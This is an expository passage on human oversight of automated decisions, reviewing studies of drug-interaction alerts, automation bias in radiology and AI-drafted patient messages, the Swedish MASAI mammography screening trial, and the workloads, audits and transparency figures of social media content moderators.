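A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested a system that showed only alerts about high-risk drug combinations. The units introduced it at different times, in random order. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the number of high-risk combinations they received fell by 12% to 14%. Staff properly monitored more of the remaining combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial compared a short list of alerts with no alerts.

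A hospital's override rate can fall when it removes alerts, even if staff pay no more attention to those that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The same fall would occur if pharmacists accepted seven alerts in 100 and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, because they would then accept seven in 50. The pharmacists would still benefit from fewer interruptions, but the hospital would need another measure, such as the number of dangerous prescriptions, to know whether patients were safer.

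Some hospitals keep more of the alerts and rank them by severity. At a specialist hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 97% of mandatory alerts, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders stopped the prescription. Reminders made up 42% of alerts but accounted for 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped. The hospital could remove them and lose little, unless that 1.3% included serious errors. The result for mandatory alerts may be weaker evidence of doctors' judgment, since a strict enough alert leaves them little choice.

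Labeling alerts by seriousness may not help on its own. When van der Sijs and colleagues added a seriousness level to the text of alerts in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. The team also asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and concluded that it had few opportunities to do so.

One proposal is to spare specialists the warnings in their own field, for example by hiding alerts about kidney damage from kidney doctors. This assumes that warnings mainly supply knowledge, but a kidney doctor who knows about an interaction can still forget to check for it. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from failing to carry out a sound plan, because the clinician was busy or had been interrupted.

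Another option is to let doctors choose when to see alerts. A hospital system described in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* shows some alerts only when a doctor presses a check button. This avoids interruptions, but a doctor in a hurry may never press the button. Most of the system's alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

### Filters that use machine learning

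Machine learning can take more of a patient's circumstances into account than a fixed rule. Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared MedAware, a commercial system, with the hospital's older rules. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably per alert, which would mean that doctors made only about 8% as many changes in total, and the benefit would depend on whether the lost changes mattered.

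The same article describes a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, where MedAware, which uses machine learning, produced 10,668 alerts about possible errors. The existing rule-based system would not have produced 68.2% of them. Reviewers checked a sample of the alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% of the sample clinically valid.

Doctors may dismiss many alerts even when the alerts are rare and mostly sound. MedGuard, a machine-learning system tested in Taiwan, produced 1,409 alerts on 52,654 outpatient prescriptions. Doctors overrode 38.7% of them, far less than usual, but reviewers judged only 2.2% of those overrides appropriate. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later evaluation of MedGuard, lists a company, AESOP Technology, among its authors' affiliations, so independent tests would be useful.

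Other filters are at an earlier stage. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines written notes about past reactions with data on drug ingredients. It outperformed conventional rules, but only on synthetic patients.

A filter trained on doctors' past responses to alerts can learn to hide warnings that they wrongly ignored. Because nobody sees the suppressed alerts, doctors also lose the chance to notice the mistake. Hospitals could log these alerts and have a pharmacist review a sample.

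### Harm to patients

Most overrides do not lead to harm. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also considered whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. If the 0.8% rate applied to the median clinician in New York, who received roughly 1,000 drug alerts a year and overrode almost all of them, that clinician would still have about eight preventable adverse events a year.

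In an intensive care study included in Poly and colleagues' review, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse events per 100 overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 per 100 they judged appropriate. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the danger is real, so this gap does not measure the effect of overriding.

It is less clear whether alerts make patients safer overall. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only seven randomised trials and one prospective cohort study that compared care with and without interaction alerts. Across 43,413 patients, the alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce deaths or the adverse interactions they targeted. The estimated odds of an adverse interaction were 14% lower with alerts,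 but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so both a useful benefit and some harm remain possible.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, is more favourable. It covers more kinds of alert, including those about doses and laboratory results. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit, but in one of them, an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

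## Doctors checking the output of AI

A drug alert appears after the doctor has made a decision, but newer AI systems often rate an image or draft a letter first, and a doctor then approves or corrects the result. Most doctors know enough to spot the AI errors in the studies below, so these studies test whether expertise protects an overseer from haste and automation bias.

### Wrong ratings at three levels of experience

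Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

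| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would rate about 71% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, and an inexperienced one about 62%. Someone who copied every suggestion would get 70% right.

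The study's summary mentions no time limit, so there is no sign that haste caused these errors. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. A radiologist can also be one category off and still order the right tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

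Expertise gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating 23% of the time with AI and 63% without it. Very experienced readers gave it 63% of the time in both conditions. Each level had only three readers, so one unusually careful person could have changed the result.

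### Cancers that the AI missed

An expert can examine a false mark from an AI system and dismiss it, but when the system misses something, there is no mark to examine. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Automation bias in action*. Their ten readers came from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose a set of mammograms on which the AI made many errors, including missing 14 cancers.

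The median reader caught 71% of those 14 cancers alone (about ten) and 39% with the AI (five or six). The readers worked fast. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median time of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it showed four or more marks.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the lower hit rate to this narrower search (Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, 2026). But a 6% drop seems too small to be the only reason the hit rate nearly halved. Readers may also have seen the cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them.

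The readers' false-alarm rate also fell, from 79% alone to 61% with the AI, on 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked. The marks on one of these mammograms had scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured readers who would otherwise have called the woman back. Fewer hits and fewer false alarms together suggest that readers had adopted a stricter threshold for calling women back. They all did the AI round second, so part of that change may have come from reading the set again.

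AI marks can also help radiologists. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. Suppose an AI system marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses ten. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, readers using it would miss about three of those ten that they would have caught without it. If the marks helped them find four more of the other 90, they would still catch more cancers overall. A test set full of AI errors shows how readers respond to an error, but the effect on patients also depends on how often the AI makes one.

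### A heart-sound system that slowly failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

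The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Participants worked in a quiet room, could replay a recording as often as they liked, and could take a break halfway.

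Their accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, which scored 90%. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but were less accurate than doctors were before seeing its recommendation. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

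Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people override bad recommendations. In the last block, however, this group was right 52% of the time, close to chance, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, the gap is too uncertain to show that deciding first does harm, but the results make a benefit unlikely.

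Among participants who decided first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, but final answers did, so these participants must have been changing right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

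A simple record of disagreements might have exposed the failure. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would disagree with this system on about a quarter of the cases in the first block and four-fifths in the last. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and to write a line whenever they disagree with it. The experiment doesn't support reading first as a way to catch errors case by case, but doctors who do so could keep the record of disagreements. Someone would still have to add up the disagreements and find out whether the doctor or the system was at fault. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than doctors under time pressure.

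A real system's reliability might fall more slowly, or fall and then recover. A doctor would also usually know more about the patient than what a heart sound reveals. The researchers expect fatigue, competing duties and time pressure to make oversight harder than it was in their quiet room.

### Drafted replies to patients

Primary care doctors face this kind of pressure in their inboxes. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, they typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 messages, or 36 seconds each. Some health systems now use AI to draft replies, which the doctor can edit before sending.

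Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

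The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. Only one doctor corrected all four. The doctors' hit rate of about one in three was no better than the 37.5% achieved by crowdworkers in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, who knew little about their subjects. The tasks differ too much to compare skill, but medical training clearly did not ensure that the doctors would notice the errors.

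Ninety percent of the doctors nevertheless said they trusted the system's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so most of what the doctors saw supported that impression. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of good drafts may have reduced the doctors' vigilance, and list confirmation bias and fatigue from overwork among other possible causes. Their experiment can't separate these causes. It also had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts, so we can't tell how many would have overlooked the blood clot on their own.

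Doctors seem to rely less on drafts in real inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. A doctor who expects to rewrite a draft may read it more carefully than Biro and colleagues' participants did. If drafts improve, doctors will have less reason to edit them and may read them less closely.

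### Skill after routine use

Regular use of AI may also change how well doctors work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres for three months before and three months after they introduced such a system.

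After the centres introduced AI, they still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared these with the earlier ones. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so changes other than the introduction of AI may have contributed to the decline. Patients in the second period may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The centres were also busier. Including examinations with AI, the study covers 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period and 795 in the first, and the heavier workload could explain some of the decline. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. If AI did cause the decline, they may have kept the skill but searched less actively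 once they were used to seeing the AI's marks.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate in the last phase was about the same as in the first. The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% across the three phases.

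The trial is stronger evidence than the Polish study because it followed the same doctors throughout and used a comparison planned in advance. But it does not rule out a loss of skill, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a drop of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Each doctor did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, so the trial can't show what years of use would do. Early training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

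### A screening trial that changed who read what

The best evidence for doctors working with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Screening radiologists are much like busy operators. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, describes their work as repetitive, with hundreds of images to interpret each week, most showing no sign of cancer. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

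The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could identify which examinations needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, a commercial system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. If the system failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination, as usual.

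Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Two readers without AI (52,872 women) |
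|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues found that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2% and raised the rate of cancer detection by 29%, with almost no change in false alarms. At the 25 to 34 seconds per reading in Taib and colleagues' experiment, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken roughly 340 to 460 hours. The actual saving may differ because Hernström and colleagues counted readings instead of minutes.

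The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not by itself prove that fewer were missed. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

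The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* leads with the 12% reduction, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, so the evidence for it is firmer.

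Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have caught some of the additional cancers anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, the type most likely to lead to needless treatment. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI support (31) than without it (40), although these numbers are too small to establish a weakness.

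### Why the trial's results differ from the experiments'

The radiologists in MASAI called back only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, rejecting about 400 of its strongest warnings despite their instructions. If they had deferred to every warning, false alarms would have risen sharply. The trial measured the whole arrangement rather than each reader's response to the AI, so its figures do not show whether low scores led radiologists to overlook cancers. If this happened, other benefits offset it enough that interval cancers did not noticeably increase.

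The MASAI trial also changed how radiologists spent their time. In most of the experiments, doctors received an AI answer along with their usual task and had to decide how much effort to spend checking it. MASAI's procedure fixed part of that effort in advance by assigning two readers to the highest-risk examinations and one to the rest, so fewer readings were needed and no radiologist had to read faster.

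The risk score was also meant to influence radiologists, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". They hoped that a high score would make a reader less likely to miss a cancer and that a low score would discourage false alarms. This influence may counteract the problem in Evans and colleagues' study, where radiologists missed more of the planted cancers when cancer was rare. It would be harmful whenever the AI gave a low score to an examination that showed cancer, as in Taib and colleagues' test set. But that test set contained as many AI misses as might occur in a very large number of ordinary examinations, whereas MASAI counted the benefits and harms at the rate they occur in screening.

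The radiologists were practised at this task. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. They also learned what happened to the women they called back. AI support raised cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 participants and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the system better and trust it more as test results confirmed its warnings. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment received no such feedback while the system failed.

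Finally, the MASAI researchers could measure the cancers that screening missed because they used a cancer registry and followed every woman for at least two years. An ordinary hospital may never learn that a doctor approved a bad draft or a wrong diagnosis. But MASAI's results for interval cancers appeared in January 2026, more than three years after recruitment ended in December 2022. A hospital would need a quicker check to catch a system that suddenly began to fail.

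Evidence from outside the trial is mostly encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations after it introduced AI, while false alarms and reading work fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists called back about the same share of women. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gains.

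But adding software to expert readers does not always improve their results by this much. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary in which screening with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. Pesapane notes that American hospitals widely adopted an older kind of software, called computer-aided detection. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

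Hernström and colleagues propose that radiologists spend the time they save on more complex work with patients. A programme short of staff might instead have each radiologist read more mammograms a day, and MASAI did not test whether radiologists would then miss more cancers.

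## Content moderators and their queues

Like the Swedish screening trial, social media companies use software to choose which items a person should look at. Content moderators then decide whether each post, picture or video may stay online. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, reported that 15,000 people did this work for Facebook and Instagram, and that outside contractors employed the overwhelming majority of them. Christopher Gray started at €12.98 an hour when he joined a contractor in Dublin in 2017. Some moderators in Hyderabad, India, started at about $3,300 a year.

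### From a report to an appeal

Suppose a Facebook user reports a comment that calls the supporters of a religious party cockroaches. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software ranks reported items, along with others it has flagged itself, by how severe they seem, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. This comment needs a reviewer who reads the language. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material that usually doesn't require a particular language, such as nudity.

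The moderator then has to apply the rule. In 2020, Facebook banned comparing people to insects on the basis of characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Party membership was not on its list, so the moderator has to decide whether the comment attacks people for their party or their religion. Gray could ignore an item, delete it or mark it as disturbing, which put a warning over it. Moderators also had to pick a reason from a long menu.

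A quality auditor may then check the decision. Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy, and auditors counted a correct decision with the wrong reason as an error. The person who posted the comment can appeal if Meta removes it, and the person who reported it can appeal if Meta leaves it up. Either may then be able to go to an out-of-court body or to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that Facebook created and financed.

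Meta also trains its software on reviewers' decisions. If many moderators share a shortcut, the software can learn it, just as a reward model can learn the shortcuts of hurried raters.

### Training and changing rules

Gray described his training as eight days of "pretty cursory" slides. Facebook said moderators received extensive training, including hands-on practice and continuing support. In 2025, Meta said reviewers of allegedly illegal content got several weeks of training, and that it regularly trained and tested all reviewers after they started.

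They need this partly because the rules keep changing. Until March 2019, Facebook's moderators had to remove praise of white supremacy but allow praise of white nationalism. Facebook then banned praise of white nationalism too. It added an exception for newsworthy images in 2016, when it removed a famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing an explosion and restored it after protests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it appeared with signs of a threat. Meta does not publish how many such changes a moderator has to learn in a year.

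### Targets for speed and accuracy

Gray's team leaders expected him to spend an average of 30 to 60 seconds on each item. When the queue backed up, he would "blast through" 1,000 items in a shift. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed and did not enforce quotas.

Valera Zaicev reviewed material from the former Soviet republics. His target was much lower at first, because apparent threats and hate speech required careful reading in several languages. It more than quadrupled when the contractor moved him to another building. The times below assume eight hours of work without a break.

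| Moderators | Items per shift | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Gray, Dublin | 600 to 800 | 36 to 48 seconds |
| Zaicev, first target | 60 to 80 | 6 to 8 minutes |
| Zaicev, later target | 350 | 82 seconds |
| Facebook average, 2020 | About 280 | About 103 seconds |

The last row divides the three million items that users and software reported on Facebook each day among 15,000 moderators working five days a week. The figure is rough because software may have handled some of the items and those moderators also covered Instagram.

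Slow tools use up some of this time. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on software for moderators, warns that every unnecessary click and second of loading adds to fatigue. For someone who reviews 700 items a shift, one extra second on each adds nearly 12 minutes.

Accuracy scores were less reliable than the 98% goal implied. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that moderators made the wrong call in more than 10% of cases. An audit measures whether the moderator agrees with the auditor, and moderators often disputed the auditors' verdicts. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a site in Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. Overturning that share would raise a score of 94% to 98%. Gray and a colleague said they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

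Chance also affects the scores. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week by a moderator who is right 98% of the time, the moderator will score below 98% in about one week out of four.

### What current figures leave out

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report on moderation at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they must describe their moderators' qualifications and languages and give the error rates of their automated systems. Since July 2025, they have had to use common templates.

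Meta listed 7,932 reviewers by EU language for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. About two-thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and those teams also cover countries outside the EU. Meta had three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, none for Irish, and one for Maltese. A single reviewer who works 40 hours a week leaves the other 128 hours uncovered. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the report for the first half of 2026.

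Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish. In the first half of 2026, it had 3,738. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review.

That leaves about 6.1 million removals involving a person, or about 1,640 per moderator. Over 125 working days, each moderator averages 13 removals a day, or one every 37 minutes. The rate is this low because it excludes items that moderators reviewed and left online. If they remove one item in ten, each moderator reviews about 130 items a day and has 220 seconds for each. If they remove one in 50, each reviews about 660 items a day and has 44 seconds for each. TikTok would have to publish the number of items its moderators reviewed for readers to know which estimate is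 closer. Even this kind of estimate isn't possible from Meta's 2025 figures, because its reviewer counts combine Facebook and Instagram while most of its removal figures cover Facebook alone.

A public EU database, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose, does not reliably fill the gap. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these statements with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, yet made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta reported extensive automation elsewhere. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative under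 its terms and conditions, but the database held only 169 million.

### Error rates and appeals

Facebook reported that its automated moderation in the same period had an accuracy of 100% (after rounding), a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Precision is the share of flagged or removed items that break a rule, and recall is the hit rate. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, a system with that precision and recall would catch 520, miss 480 and flag about 22 harmless ones. It would still classify 99.95% of all posts correctly, because almost all of them are harmless. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

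All of these rates describe software. Meta also audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, but its 2025 report does not include the results. Appeal outcomes are the nearest public substitute. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed since the DSA began to apply. The table shows removals of ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

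| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
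| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so these shares do not show how many removals were wrong. Meta also does not separate appeals against people's decisions from appeals against the software's. Appeals succeeded less often for bullying and threats, where people made most of the removals, than for nudity. This may be because moderators make fewer mistakes than the software, but it may also be because it is easier to see that a picture contains no nudity than to overrule a colleague about an insult.

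Users can also take a dispute outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears cases about six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave reported hate speech online and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). Users chose to pursue these disputes, too. Outside reviewers may lack the authority to correct a platform's mistakes. Of 491 out-of-court decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, 295 went against Meta, which says it implemented the decisions in only 32% of disputes.

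### Speed, distress and the length of a shift

Zaicev told Barrett that quality declined when his target rose to 350 items a day, and that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. If so, haste mainly makes moderators miss violations. But the move also ended his daily contact with Facebook employees who knew the region, and his new supervisors did not recognise local slurs or terrorist organisations. We therefore can't tell from his account how much of the decline came from having less time and how much from having less local knowledge to draw on.

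There are few controlled studies of working moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations of why a post might be hateful would speed moderators up. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%. For a moderator who averages 45 seconds an item, that saves about three seconds, which could go towards 50 more items a day or a little more thought about the hard ones, depending largely on the employer's targets.

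*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) used a larger group, 1,854 American adults. Each person judged which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to break a policy resembling X's. The researchers recorded how long people took but did not vary the time allowed, so the study can't show whether time pressure makes judgments worse. The participants were also members of the public, without a moderator's training or practice.

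Evidence that the work harms moderators' health is much stronger. Gray and his colleague Sean Burke described insomnia, nightmares and unwanted memories of what they had seen, and both said doctors had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020, Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States. Accenture, another contractor, asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to the disorder.

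Distressed moderators do not necessarily make worse decisions. In *HateBuffer* (2025), participants moderated hateful comments in their original form or with the target's identity hidden or the offensive language softened. Average accuracy was 79% with the original text and between 75% and 80% in the other groups, with no significant difference. This suggests that a platform can soften text without making moderators less accurate. The result is weak evidence about the effects of months of exposure to violent video.

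Distress could also affect decisions by reducing moderators' attention. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that many moderators at a site in Texas tried to focus on their work as little as possible by listening to music or watching films. Barrett presents this as a reaction to a difficult workplace, and it may also have protected them from the material, but no one measured how many more errors they made.

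There is little evidence on whether moderators' decisions get worse during a shift. Neither these studies nor the platforms' reports compare the first hour with the last. Research on radar operators and on students labelling tweets gives reason to expect some decline, but moderators' work is more varied than watching a dial and more upsetting than labelling tweets. Platforms could check for a decline by sorting their audit scores by hour of the shift.

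### When the rule is unclear

More time would help a moderator look up a slur or read the rest of a conversation, but not determine whether a rule about religion protects the supporters of a religious party. Facebook's policy team told Barrett that it wrote very detailed rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible, but the rules still don't settle every case. Gray once deleted a picture of a motionless baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he believed it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, Gray's decision counted as an error and the picture went back online.

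*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) provides large-scale evidence of this kind of disagreement. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct, with three people judging each tweet. They agreed only moderately on what was hateful, and most on the extreme cases. They were research annotators, whereas platform moderators have auditors who may push them towards a common reading of the rules.

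Disagreement among careful reviewers limits how well any moderator can score against an auditor. Suppose that careful reviewers would split evenly on 10% of the items in a queue and all agree on the rest. Even with unlimited time, a moderator and an auditor would agree on only 95% of items. They could reach 98% only if reviewers were evenly split on no more than 4% of items. A majority vote of three reviewers would not help with the split items, since a second panel of three would be as likely to reach the opposite verdict as the same one.

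Clearer rules and shared training can raise this ceiling by leading reviewers to the same answer, though that answer may still be poor. In late 2025, the measured share of nudity on Instagram rose by about half. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labelled samples, so the amount of nudity that users saw may not have changed.

### The harder queue that automation leaves

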